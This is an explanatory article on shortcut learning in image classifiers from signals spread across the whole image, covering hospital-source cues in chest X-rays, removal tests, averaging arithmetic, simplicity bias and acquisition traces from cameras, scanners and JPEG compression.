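# Shortcut learning from signals spread across the whole input

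## What is a spatially distributed shortcut?

Shortcut learning is the tendency of neural networks to solve a task using a cue that nobody intended them to use. A shortcut is spatially distributed if its cue lies over much or all of the image, and localised if the cue occupies a small region that one can name. Suppose a network is trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats far more pneumonia than the other. The network can score well by identifying which hospital each film comes from. If it does this from a metal marker that only one hospital places in the corner of its films, the shortcut is localised. The network could also use a slight difference in contrast over the whole film, caused by the hospitals' different machines, which would be a spatially distributed shortcut. Researchers also call such shortcuts diffuse, global or non-localised.

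The practical difference is that anyone can crop off a corner, and nobody can crop off the contrast.

### How researchers train and test an image classifier

A network receives an image as a grid of numbers, one per pixel if the image is greyscale. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the last layer gives a score for each category. The numbers computed between the input and the scores are the network's internal features. During training, an algorithm compares the scores with the correct labels for many images and adjusts the network's parameters, often millions of them, so that the scores match the labels more closely. This procedure gives the network no information about why an image has its label.

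Researchers usually split their images at random into training, tuning and test sets. They keep the test images out of training and tuning, so a good test score rules out plain memorising. But a random split puts images from the same hospitals and scanners in every set. Accidental correlations in the training images therefore tend to appear in the test images too, and the score overstates how well the model will do elsewhere. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem across popular datasets. An external test avoids it by using data from a source, such as another hospital, that supplied no training data.

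Medical studies mostly report the score as an AUC (or AUROC), the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random film with pneumonia a higher score than a random film without it, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. Calculating the AUC doesn't require a cut-off above which a film counts as positive, but the result does depend on the mix of patients.

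Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) give an example of that dependence in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They had films from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. A ranking based only on source, with every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, reached an AUC of 0.861. About nine in ten of the pneumonia films came from Mount Sinai and about four in five of the others from the NIH, so in most pairs of one pneumonia film and one other, the pneumonia film ranked higher. A network trained on films from both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new films from those sources and 0.815 on films from a third source, in Indiana.

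### The definition

The current use of the word "shortcut" goes back to Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020). *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as those of the real world. Only some of the rules a network could follow fit the training images, and the paper classifies these by how well they generalize. Overfitted rules fail on new images of the same kind. Shortcuts work on those images but fail on images that differ systematically from the training set. The intended solution works on both kinds of images.

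Their toy example has stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared top right or bottom left, and moons top left or bottom right. A small network sorted new images with the same layout easily and dropped to guessing when the shapes moved. It had learned position. Shape would also have fitted the training images, and so would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The data could not tell the three rules apart. (A convolutional network, the type common in image work, applies the same small filters everywhere in the picture, and by design it could not have taken this particular shortcut.)

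Which rule is "intended" depends on what people want, as Geirhos and colleagues admit. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, illustrates this with a standard test set of land birds and waterbirds. The water behind a duck is a spurious cue if the question is what the bird looks like, but the right evidence if the question is where it lives. The survey adds that a spurious correlation in the data becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it, which matters a good deal for distributed cues.

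The "harder conditions" in the definition have to include more than a change of hospital. Zech and colleagues point out that patients with a collapsed lung often already have a chest tube by the time of the X-ray, and a network may learn to find the tube. Since hospitals everywhere treat the condition this way, such a model could pass a test on X-rays from other hospitals and still be of little use in an emergency department, where the patients have no tube yet.

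### One corner or the whole film

Zech and colleagues found something close to both the marker and the contrast in one network. They trained it to name the hospital each film came from, and it did so correctly for 99.95% of the NIH films. They then divided its last layer of image features into a grid of 7 by 7 cells and computed how strongly each cell alone pointed to the NIH. The corners were especially strong, partly because technicians place a metal token there to mark left and right. Yet on 100 NIH films, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells each identified the source with at least 95% certainty, and no film had fewer than 21 such cells. The count probably makes the information look more evenly spread than it is, because a cell that deep in a network draws on an area of the image much larger than its own square, but it is still hard to explain by tokens alone.

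The team suspected subtle differences in how each hospital takes, processes and compresses its films. Patterns like these are called acquisition traces. They come from the device, its settings or later processing, and don't depend on what is pictured. *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) compares them to a distinctive "style" that scanners and protocols give a hospital's images.

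Nobody knows exactly where the cue is in real films, so some researchers plant their own. *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance* (2021) marked small photographs either with a line of three pixels in the upper left corner, red for one class and blue for the other, or with a faint mask of random noise over the whole picture, one mask per class. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, similarly added small squares or noise on every pixel to X-rays and skin photographs. Planted cues are cleaner than those in real hospital images, but they allow a direct comparison between localized and distributed shortcuts.

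Müller, Jacobs and colleagues (2022), in *Localized Shortcut Removal*, present a method that works less well when a shortcut is spread across the image. They assume that shortcuts are smaller than real features, and put a small network in front of the classifier to find and paint over suspiciously predictive spots. They tested the method on photographs of geese and pelicans. A planted logo had cut accuracy from 79% to 52%, and the method brought it back to 74%. When the planted cue was a text watermark across the entire image, accuracy recovered from 52% to only 61%. They leave global cues such as ambient lighting to future work.

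In this literature, "distributed" can also mean spread across a network's layers. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Tsoy, 2025) finds that shortcut learning is distributed in this sense. Even a cue in a single pixel could be.

### Looking inside a network

To find out what a network's internal features contain, researchers freeze the network and train a small classifier, called a probe, on the features of one layer. If the probe can predict the hospital, that layer encodes the hospital. Boland and colleagues trained probes at several depths to predict the disease label and measured the probes' confidence. When the training data contained the noise cue, the probes were far too confident even in the earliest layers, whereas with the squares this happened only in later layers. The team attributes this to noise consisting of simple local patterns, which a network hardly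 needs to process.

Encoding is weaker than use. A network uses an attribute if changing the attribute changes the output, and a probe alone cannot establish that.

A saliency map is meant to show which input regions most influenced the output. The simplest kind takes the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. In principle, this works tolerably well when the cue is a token in a corner. A distributed cue gives the map no single place to mark, and a scattered map is ambiguous. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) builds a measure of shortcut reliance from such maps and examines which regions of chest X-rays contribute to it. Contributions came from all over the X-rays. The paper interprets this as a sign of a diffuse shortcut but does not treat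 it as certain, partly because the visible evidence of the disease (fluid around the lungs) has no fixed place either.

Any image can also be described by spatial frequency, as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad ones that change slowly across the picture to fine ones that change from pixel to pixel. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading, so a low-pass filter, which keeps only these, leaves a blurred image. High frequencies carry edges and fine texture, so a high-pass filter leaves something like a sketch of outlines and grain. Geirhos and colleagues mention shortcut cues in high-frequency patterns that are almost invisible to people, and the 2024 survey describes a test that removes one band of frequencies after another to see which ones a classifier depends on. A cue's frequency is separate from its location, so a fine grain may occupy a narrow band of frequencies and still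 cover the whole image.

### Two things "removing a confounder" can mean

A confounder is a variable that is linked to both the input and the label and can create an association between them, even though it isn't what the task is about. In the pneumonia example, the confounder is the hospital, which affects both how an X-ray looks and how likely the patient is to be ill. In causal inference, the word means a common cause. Many machine-learning papers use it more loosely to mean the shortcut feature itself, which the 2024 survey advises against.

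Removing a confounder can mean editing the input to try to delete the confounding information from the image. Masking covers a region, cropping cuts it away, and filtering removes some of the frequencies.

Researchers may instead have left every pixel alone and changed the sample or the statistics. Matching selects patients so that the groups are alike in the confounder. Stratifying compares patients only within a group, such as one hospital. Regressing out means estimating how much of the outcome the confounder predicts and analysing what is left over. All three are meant to make the confounding information useless for guessing the label. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists both masking and resampling as methods that work on the data. That classification is reasonable, but the two affect a distributed signal quite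 differently.

An experiment by Zech and colleagues illustrates the statistical kind. The team drew training cohorts of 10,000 patients from each of the two large sources and varied only how the pneumonia cases were split between them. When the pneumonia rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the network scored 0.899 on new films from the same sources and 0.641 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 5% at both, it scored 0.739 and 0.732. The gap closed without any edits to the films. A network could presumably still have been trained to identify the hospital as easily as before, but doing so no longer helped predict pneumonia in the training data.

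Conversely, *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) stresses that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut, so degrading the image and breaking the correlation between the cue and the label are distinct interventions. Its experiments control this correlation directly by setting the probability that a planted texture matches the correct label.

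### Two ways to run a removal test

A removal test deletes or degrades part of the input and measures how well a model can still predict the label. The test has two versions, which can give very different results. In test-time removal, researchers train a model on intact images and test it on altered ones. In retrained removal, they train a new model on altered images and test it on images altered in the same way.

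In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network to 76.68% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. So about 63 of the 76 points the original network lost were due to the altered photographs being unlike its training data, rather than to missing information.

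Removing part of an image at test time makes a drop in accuracy hard to interpret. If accuracy drops when one covers the lungs in an X-ray, the network may have relied on the lungs, or it may just not have been trained on X-rays with a blacked-out center.

Retraining deals with that problem but introduces another. The new model differs from the original, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, and it will fit whatever information is left. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) points out that this information can include features the original model ignored, for instance because they duplicated something it already had. *Mask of truth* (2024) trained five separate models on five versions of a set of X-rays, including the full images, the lungs alone and everything except the lungs. If the model trained without the lungs does well, the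 rest of the image must contain information about the label, but this doesn't show whether the model trained on full images used that information.

A failure after retraining shows only that this type of network could not find the signal in this amount of data. A larger network, or one trained on more films, might find it.

### When a signal becomes a shortcut

A distributed signal becomes a shortcut only when a model trained for another purpose relies on it. In *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, Menéndez Fernández-Miranda, Marqués Fraguela and colleagues (2024) provide a borderline case. They trained a network to recognise COVID-19 on 300 films, half from patients and half from healthy controls. All the films came from one model of X-ray machine, so the network could not use the machine to predict the label. When the team grouped test films from three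 makes of machine by the network's internal features, the films clustered by machine rather than by disease, even after cropping to the central part of the image. The network had encoded a signal that ran through the film but that it could not have learned to use for detecting COVID-19.

The same network dropped to chance on one of the other machines. Unfamiliar images are enough to explain the drop, although a failed shortcut would look the same. That machine converts radiation into grey levels along a linear curve instead of a logarithmic one, and it also processes its images differently, so the study, with only 94 test films per set, does not show which difference caused the drop.

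The same distinction applies to patients' self-reported race, which networks can predict from medical images. A network trained to predict race is doing the task it was given. The signal for race becomes a shortcut only if a network trained to find disease relies on it.

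## How can a signal too faint to see in any one place decide the answer?

Suppose one hospital's films are brighter than another's, but by much less than neighbouring pixels usually differ. Nobody could see the difference at any one point, and measuring a single pixel would hardly help. The average brightness of the whole film can still identify the hospital, because averaging cancels most of the random variation between pixels and preserves the difference between the hospitals.

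### Averaging fifty thousand pixels

A simplified model shows how large this effect can be. An image has n pixels and belongs to one of two classes. In one class every pixel is brighter than normal by a small amount ε, and in the other every pixel is darker by ε. Each pixel also varies at random, independently of the others, with standard deviation σ. This noise stands for everything in the image unrelated to the class, which in an X-ray includes most of the patient's anatomy.

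At a single pixel, the two class averages differ by 2ε. The separation in units of the noise σ, called d′ ("d-prime"), is therefore 2ε/σ.

Now take the average of all n pixels. The class averages are still 2ε apart, since every pixel carries the same shift, but the noise shrinks. Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of n pixels has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², which leaves σ²/n, or a standard deviation of σ/√n. For the whole image, therefore,

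d′ = 2ε√n/σ.

The AUC follows from this. Draw one image at random from each class and subtract the average of the darker-class image from that of the brighter-class image. The difference has a mean of 2ε and a standard deviation of √2·σ/√n, because the variances of the two images add. The ranking is correct whenever the difference is positive. If the noise follows a bell curve, that happens with probability

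AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 50,176 and √n = 224. Let ε be one hundredth of σ. On the usual grey scale from 0 to 255, if σ were 50, this would be a shift of half a grey level. One pixel then has a d′ of 0.02 and an AUC of 0.506, barely above chance. The whole image has a d′ of 4.48 and an AUC of 0.999. One ninth of the pixels gives 0.85, and 5% of them gives 0.76. Deleting one ninth of the image lowers d′ by only about 6%, and the AUC still rounds to 0.999. (These figures, like the others worked out below from the same model, are illustrations and don't describe any real set of films.)

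*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) contains essentially the same calculation. Its artificial data have one strong feature, which matches the label perhaps 95% of the time, and many weak ones, each shifted slightly according to class. The average of n weak features predicts the class correctly more than 99% of the time once the shift reaches 3/√n of the noise's standard deviation, or about 0.013 of it for 50,176 features. A classifier trained only for accuracy will therefore rely heavily on the weak features, even though a strong one is available.

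This reliance makes the classifier fragile. An adversary who shifts every weak feature by 2ε toward the wrong class reverses the average, and a classifier that uses only the average is right less than 1% of the time. A new scanner could cause similar errors by accident. If it darkened every image by 2ε, images from the brighter class would look just as the darker class did in training, and the classifier would get nearly all of them wrong while still getting the darker class right.

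### When the pixels share their noise

Real pixels don't vary independently. If the exposure varies from film to film, for instance, all the pixels of a film become brighter or darker together. The simplest way to include this is to give the noise in every pair of pixels the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum then consists of n variances of σ² and n(n−1) covariances of ρσ², so the variance of the average is (σ²/n)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]. Averaging n such pixels is only as good as averaging

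n/(1 + (n−1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective number of pixels can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the image.

If the noise in every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.001, which would be hard to notice in any one pair, the 50,176 pixels are equivalent to an effective number of only 980 independent pixels. With a signal three times as strong as before (ε/σ = 0.03), the AUC of the whole image is 0.91, whereas with independent noise it would be indistinguishable from 1. Removing one ninth of the image lowers the effective number to 978, and the AUC still rounds to 0.91. One ninth alone has an effective number of 848 and an AUC of 0.89.

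A crop can do nearly as well as the whole image here because equal correlation amounts to adding the same random number to every pixel, like a random exposure. With ρ = 0.001, this number has a standard deviation of about 0.032σ, roughly the size of the class shift. Averaging a few thousand pixels removes most of the pixel-by-pixel noise, but you can't tell from more pixels whether the image is bright because of its class or its exposure, since they all have the same exposure.

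Neuroscientists have studied this problem with neurons in place of pixels. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* reports that single neurons often detect a weak stimulus about as well as the whole visual system does, even though pooling many independent neurons should do better. Correlated noise may explain this. *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* suggests that such noise should be expected because the cortex receives its input from a smaller population of neurons and inherits their noise. Some of that noise changes the neurons' activity exactly as the signal would, so adding neurons cannot average it away.

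Random exposure lowers the AUC in the model above only because it moves all pixels together, as the class does. If the class instead brightened half of the pixels and darkened the other half, subtracting one half from the other would cancel the exposure, and the AUC would return to almost 1.

Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, tested for such a ceiling in recordings of about 18,000 to 21,000 neurons from the visual cortex of each of five mice. The strongest noise patterns overlapped with the signal, but too little to impose a limit. Extrapolating from one mouse's recordings, they estimate that information grows roughly with the square root of the number of neurons, whereas it would grow in proportion to the number if the noise were independent. Earlier studies of large recordings had reported a ceiling, so even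 with this much data, whether one finds a ceiling depends on how one models the noise. For images, too, a small average correlation between pixels does not show whether pooling has a limit.

The distance over which the noise is correlated also matters. Suppose the noise is identical within each block of 8 by 8 pixels and independent between blocks. The image then provides 784 independent measurements, not so far from 980, and with ε/σ = 0.03 its AUC is 0.88. One contiguous ninth of the image contains only about 87 blocks, so its AUC drops to 0.65. A random 5% of the pixels, scattered over the whole image, would fall in about 96% of the blocks and keep the AUC at 0.88. A small crop performs about as well as the whole image only if the noise that limits the whole image also extends across the crop.

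### Redundant, accumulated and relational signals

A signal that covers an image can be redundant, accumulated or relational. It is redundant if each part is enough by itself, like the same watermark printed in every corner. It is accumulated if each part is weak but the parts add up. It is relational if the information is in how distant parts compare. For example, the left half might be slightly brighter than the right in one class and slightly darker in the other. If exposure also varied widely between images, the brightness of either half alone would give almost no information about the class.

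The table compares accumulated, redundant and relational signals in the model. The accumulated row uses independent noise and ε/σ = 0.01. The redundant row uses the shared noise of the previous example. The relational row uses ε/σ = 0.01 with opposite signs in the two halves, plus a random exposure with a standard deviation of half σ. The ninth is always the top left one.

| Signal | AUC, whole image | AUC without one ninth | AUC of that ninth alone |
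|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.85 |
| Redundant | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Relational | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.51 |

Deleting a ninth makes almost no difference in any row, so a test that deletes one patch at a time can't distinguish these structures. Keeping only one patch is far more informative. Researchers tried both in the experiments on predicting race from X-rays. The patch's position also matters for a relational signal. The central ninth spans both halves of the image, and its AUC would be 0.85.

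The table shows results for the best possible classifier on the pixels that remain, so it describes retrained removal. Test-time removal can give quite different results. For example, a fixed classifier might average all pixels and call an image "bright" if the average is above some threshold. Blacking out one ninth of the pixels lowers every image's average by a similar amount. The ranking of the images, and so the AUC, hardly changes, but nearly all the images may now fall below the threshold.

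A strong accumulated signal can also look redundant. With independent noise and ε/σ = 0.03, one ninth of the pixels alone reaches an AUC of 0.999, because tripling the shift exactly offsets using a ninth of the pixels. One would have to keep removing pixels until the AUC dropped to see that the parts add up.

Parity is an extreme relational signal. The label depends on whether an odd number of certain inputs are switched on, so someone who knows all but one of those inputs can still only guess the label. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained two kinds of network on such problems: a plain multilayer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer, and a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Both learned the rule for 16-bit strings from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of all possible strings, but both found longer strings harder.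 Networks can thus learn a purely relational rule, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of parts to compare.

Photographs seem to contain a lot of redundancy. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) studied networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They gradually removed the pixels that mattered least to a network's confidence until only 5% of each photograph remained. People could make little of the remaining pixels, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the full photographs. New networks trained only on these pixels lost little accuracy. But pixels chosen for one network worked poorly for others. One network classified its own sets of pixels with 94.8% accuracy, while three others scored between 25.8% and 29.2% on the same sets, where chance is 10%.

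Carter and colleagues conclude that the photographs contain many different statistical patterns a network could rely on. That is plausible, but the 5% is not comparable with the 5% in the averaging example. A network that had seen the whole photograph chose which pixels to keep, so the positions of those pixels may reveal its answer. Random sets of the same size were much less predictive. Hooker and colleagues avoided this problem in their retraining experiment by choosing the surviving tenth of the pixels at random, and the new network still did fairly well. Their result fits the example with blocks, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph are alike and a scattered tenth still samples nearly every part of the scene.

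### How a network does the averaging

Convolutional networks have most of these operations built in. Each small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, computes the same weighted sum at every position, which produces a map of responses. The map shows local brightness if the filter's weights are equal, and edges or grain if they add up to zero. Many networks then average each final map over all positions, a step called global average pooling, and compute the class scores from these averages. The model above needs only one brightness filter, one average and one weight.

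Detecting faint grain requires another step before averaging. A grain-detecting filter's responses are positive in some places and negative in others, so their plain average would be close to zero. But between layers, most networks apply a function called a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The average of what remains grows with the amount of grain, so a network can pool a faint texture as well as a faint shift in brightness.

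Sharing one filter across all positions also helps the network learn. A set of 10,000 training images of this size contains about 500 million pixel positions, and each provides some evidence about the same few weights. Positions in the same image share noise, so they are equivalent to fewer than 500 million independent examples, but still a large number. However, averaging over positions discards where each response came from. If the network needs to compare the left half of the image with the right, it has to do so before the averaging, in a layer where a unit can draw on a wide area of the image.

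Networks without convolution can find spread-out signals too. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) generated points with 100 coordinates, one of which indicated the class while the other 99 were noise. They then rotated the data at random, which spread the class information over all 100 coordinates. A perceptron with ten hidden layers classified new points perfectly, and its decisions were far more sensitive to movement along the informative direction than along any other they measured. This was an easy case because the informative direction contained no noise.

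### Why training favours a large cue

The averaging argument concerns how much information a faint signal carries, not whether a network will use it when better evidence is present. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish two properties of a cue that bear on this second question. Predictivity is how often the cue points to the right label, and availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Availability is harder to define, and they mostly work with properties that should affect it, such as a cue's size or strength.

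The main image experiment used pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, each containing one circle and one square at random positions. The colour of each shape encoded a number, and the sign of that number matched the label with a set probability. The square was the core feature, correct 90% of the time. The circle was the potential shortcut, and its area varied from 400 to 2,000 pixels. The researchers trained ResNet18, a widely used convolutional network with 18 layers, and measured how much more it relied on the circle than a statistically optimal classifier would.

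When each shape matched the correct label 90% of the time, the excess reliance on the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle had four times the area of the square, ResNet18 relied on the circle too much even when it was the less predictive of the two.

Each shape had a single colour, so one pixel inside the circle carried as much information as the whole circle. The extra pixels in a larger circle must therefore have affected the training, since averaging out noise can't explain the result. A circle of 1,600 pixels covers only about 3% of the picture, so applying this result to a cue that covers the whole picture is an extrapolation.

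Their tests on more natural images partly close that gap. They trained ResNet18 to tell land birds from waterbirds, using photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time, and the background did so less often. The team placed the bird in the middle of a 3 by 3 grid and removed between one and eight of the surrounding cells from the training images. The more background they removed, the better the network did on images where the bird and background didn't match. Enlarging the bird or removing the background's colour also helped.

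A short calculation shows why the number of pixels a cue covers should matter. Take a network with one weight per pixel, all starting at zero, whose output is the weighted sum of the pixels. The first step of gradient descent, the usual training procedure, moves each weight in proportion to how strongly its pixel varies with the label, which in the averaging model is ε. For an image of the brighter class, each pixel then adds an amount proportional to ε² to the output, so all n pixels together add an amount proportional to nε². To change the output as much, a cue in a single pixel would need a shift of ε√n, or 224ε in an image of this size. A cue filling a 20-by-20 patch would need a shift of about 11ε.

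The same quantity, ε√n, appears in the formula for d′, so in the averaging model a cue that carries more information is also faster to learn. The circle experiment separates the two, since a larger circle lets gradient descent learn the cue faster without giving the classifier any more information.

Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from nonlinearity, meaning steps such as the ReLU that make a network more than one big weighted sum. Hermann and colleagues analyse very wide networks with two layers, for which the mathematics simplifies. They find no availability bias in linear networks. In networks with ReLUs, its direction depends on the sign of

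(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)(a₁ − a₂),

where a is a feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. A positive value means a bias towards the more available feature. If the features are equally predictive, the value is always positive. If the more available feature is less predictive, its availability can still outweigh the difference.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, do find a shortcut bias in linear networks. They consider training data in which most images belong to groups that follow the shortcut. If the groups are equally far from the origin and lie in perpendicular directions, the trained network gives group k a weight of size

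πₖm/(V + πₖm²),

where πₖ is the group's share of the images, m its distance from the origin and V the average variance within groups. If V is zero, πₖ cancels and rare groups count as much as common ones. If V is larger, common groups get more weight, and the shortcut with them. The analysis by Hermann and colleagues assumes that variance is small, so the two results are compatible. Real images vary a lot within any group, which makes the result of Lim and colleagues hard to dismiss as a special case.

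Lim and colleagues also tested the effect of a shortcut's size by planting a patch in the corner of handwritten digit images. They measured availability by comparing a labelling with the patterns that the network learns fastest. The shortcut's availability rose as they enlarged the patch from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels.

### Simplicity bias and its limits

Many researchers regard this as part of a broader tendency called simplicity bias, in which networks trained by gradient descent tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones. There is no agreed measure of simplicity. Paren lists several candidates, including the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and how well a simple probe can read the feature from an untrained network. The average brightness of an image is a weighted sum with equal weights, so it would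 count as simple on practically any of these measures, while a diagnosis that depends on the shape of a shadow would not.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. The true label depends on whether two inputs agree or differ, so neither input predicts it alone. A spurious feature is simpler to learn because it matches the label in most examples. The network learns this feature first, at an exponential rate, which suppresses learning of the true rule. If the exceptions are rare enough, the network classifies almost all ordinary examples correctly and almost all exceptions incorrectly, even with enough data to learn the true rule if the spurious feature were absent. The proof still holds when the inputs are rotated, so it also covers a spurious feature spread across all of them.

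LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof of this bias requires the proportion of exceptions to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. When the proportion stays fixed, their preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the true rule too, without forgetting the spurious one. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a threshold for a toy linear model. If the shortcut matches the label with probability α, the model starts to favour it once the shortcut's strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the core feature. The shortcut must be about 11% stronger than the core feature when α = 0.95, and five times as strong when α = 0.6.

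Paren's experiments support the same conclusion. With two parity features of different length and reliability, and at least 80,000 training examples, both kinds of network learned to use the better feature in every case. With less data, they could rely on the easier features instead. In one set-up, five short features were each right 60% of the time and one longer feature was always right. If the short features' errors are independent, a majority vote of the five is right only 68% of the time. Yet with 8,000 examples, both kinds of network generally failed to use the perfect feature when it was 10 bits or longer.

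The training algorithm also matters. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent with Muon, a newer algorithm that learns different features at a more even pace. The task was to recognise handwritten digits that also contained a spurious pixel. The paper reports that gradient descent did better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, and that Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

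Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict when a network will move from one feature to another. They treat learning as a way to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. The total cost of a rule is

L + N × (bits per label),

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, N is the number of training examples, and the last term is the number of bits needed to correct the rule's errors. A crude shortcut has a small L but leaves more errors to correct. As N grows, the errors come to dominate the cost, and a complicated but more accurate rule becomes the cheaper description. If such a rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per label, for example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

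They tested this on handwritten digits with two added cues, a colour and a small watermark in the rightmost column of pixels. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. When the colour was a simple but unreliable shortcut, more data made the networks rely more on the digit's shape. The watermarks predicted the label well, but only for a network that had memorised many arbitrary patterns. With enough data, the networks switched from using the digit's shape to using the watermark.

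More training data could either reduce or increase a network's reliance on spread-out signals. A uniform difference in brightness is simple to describe and should resemble the colour, so more data should reduce reliance on it if the intended evidence is more accurate. The individual traces of dozens of scanners would take much longer to learn and might resemble the watermarks, in which case a larger training set from the same hospitals could make a network rely on them more.

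## What traces do cameras, scanners and file formats leave across an image?

Most steps between a scene and a stored image process the whole frame in the same way. For instance, a camera applies the same contrast curve to every pixel, and JPEG compression applies the same rounding rule to every block of pixels. Such steps can leave the kind of cue the averaging model describes, which is too weak to notice at any one point but is repeated thousands of times.

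### From the lens to the file

Glass bends blue light more than red, so a lens projects the colours at slightly different sizes. The mismatch grows with distance from the centre of the picture and puts thin coloured fringes on the edges of objects. The colours also come into focus at slightly different distances, which can leave one colour channel blurrier than the others. Both effects are called chromatic aberration. Lenses also tend to slightly darken the borders of the picture, which is called vignetting. Van Hoorick and Vondrick (2020), in *Dissecting Image Crops*, note that nearly every modern camera leaves such subtle lens artefacts.

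The sensor then adds noise. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the count varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. A higher ISO setting amplifies the image and this noise together. Pixels also differ slightly in sensitivity, so a camera leaves the same faint pattern on all its photographs. Most colour sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels, which creates correlations that repeat across the frame.

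Next, the camera or X-ray machine converts the measured intensities into grey levels using a curve, and a steeper curve gives more contrast. One pixel reveals almost nothing about the curve, because a brighter or darker object could have produced the same grey level, but the distribution of grey levels over the whole image reveals much more. Differences in exposure and processing are also one possible explanation for how models can predict a patient's race from X-rays.

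Resizing leaves a pattern because new pixels are mixtures of old ones. When a program enlarges a picture by linear interpolation, a new pixel that falls on an old one along a row copies it, including its noise. A new pixel halfway between two old ones is their average, and if their noise is independent, its noise has half the variance. Noisier and less noisy pixels therefore alternate at a spacing that depends on the enlargement factor. Other interpolation methods use more neighbours or different weights.

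Many programs also sharpen images automatically. A common method, unsharp masking, subtracts some of a blurred copy:

sharpened = α × original + (1 − α) × blurred.

In a smooth area the blurred copy equals the original, so nothing changes. Detail so fine that blurring removes it entirely grows in contrast by a factor of α. Grain and edges become stronger everywhere.

JPEG compression usually stores colour more coarsely than brightness. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a weighted sum of 64 wave patterns. It then rounds each weight to a multiple of a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings. With a step of 10, for example, a weight of 23 becomes 20. All blocks share the same table of step sizes, so every block adds evidence about the quality setting.

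### Locating a patch by its colour fringes

Chromatic aberration caused an early, well-known case of shortcut learning. *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) trained a network on pairs of patches from the same photograph. The network had to choose which of eight positions around the first patch the second one occupied, a task meant to teach it about objects without labels. The researchers left a gap between the patches and shifted each one at random by up to 7 pixels to stop the network from matching lines that continued from one patch into the next.

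The network could still use the fringes. They indicate where a patch lay relative to the lens, and the relative position of two patches is easy to work out from their absolute positions. To check this, the team trained a network to predict absolute coordinates from single patches. On the 10% of images where this network did best, its average error was 31% smaller than chance, according to Van Hoorick and Vondrick. When the team removed the colour variation between green and magenta, the advantage shrank to 13%. *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) later addressed the problem by blurring only the colour channels, since people are not very sensitive to fine colour detail.

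To detect cropped photographs, Van Hoorick and Vondrick deliberately trained a network to predict position. They divided uncropped Flickr photographs into a 4 by 4 grid, and the network had to name the cell that a small patch came from. It was right about 21% of the time, against 6% by chance. It did best on patches with many edges, where fringes show, and badly on smooth or blurry ones. Its accuracy rose considerably when the green fringes were artificially exaggerated in one direction, and also when the vignetting was made stronger, so the network was using these traces and not merely encoding them.

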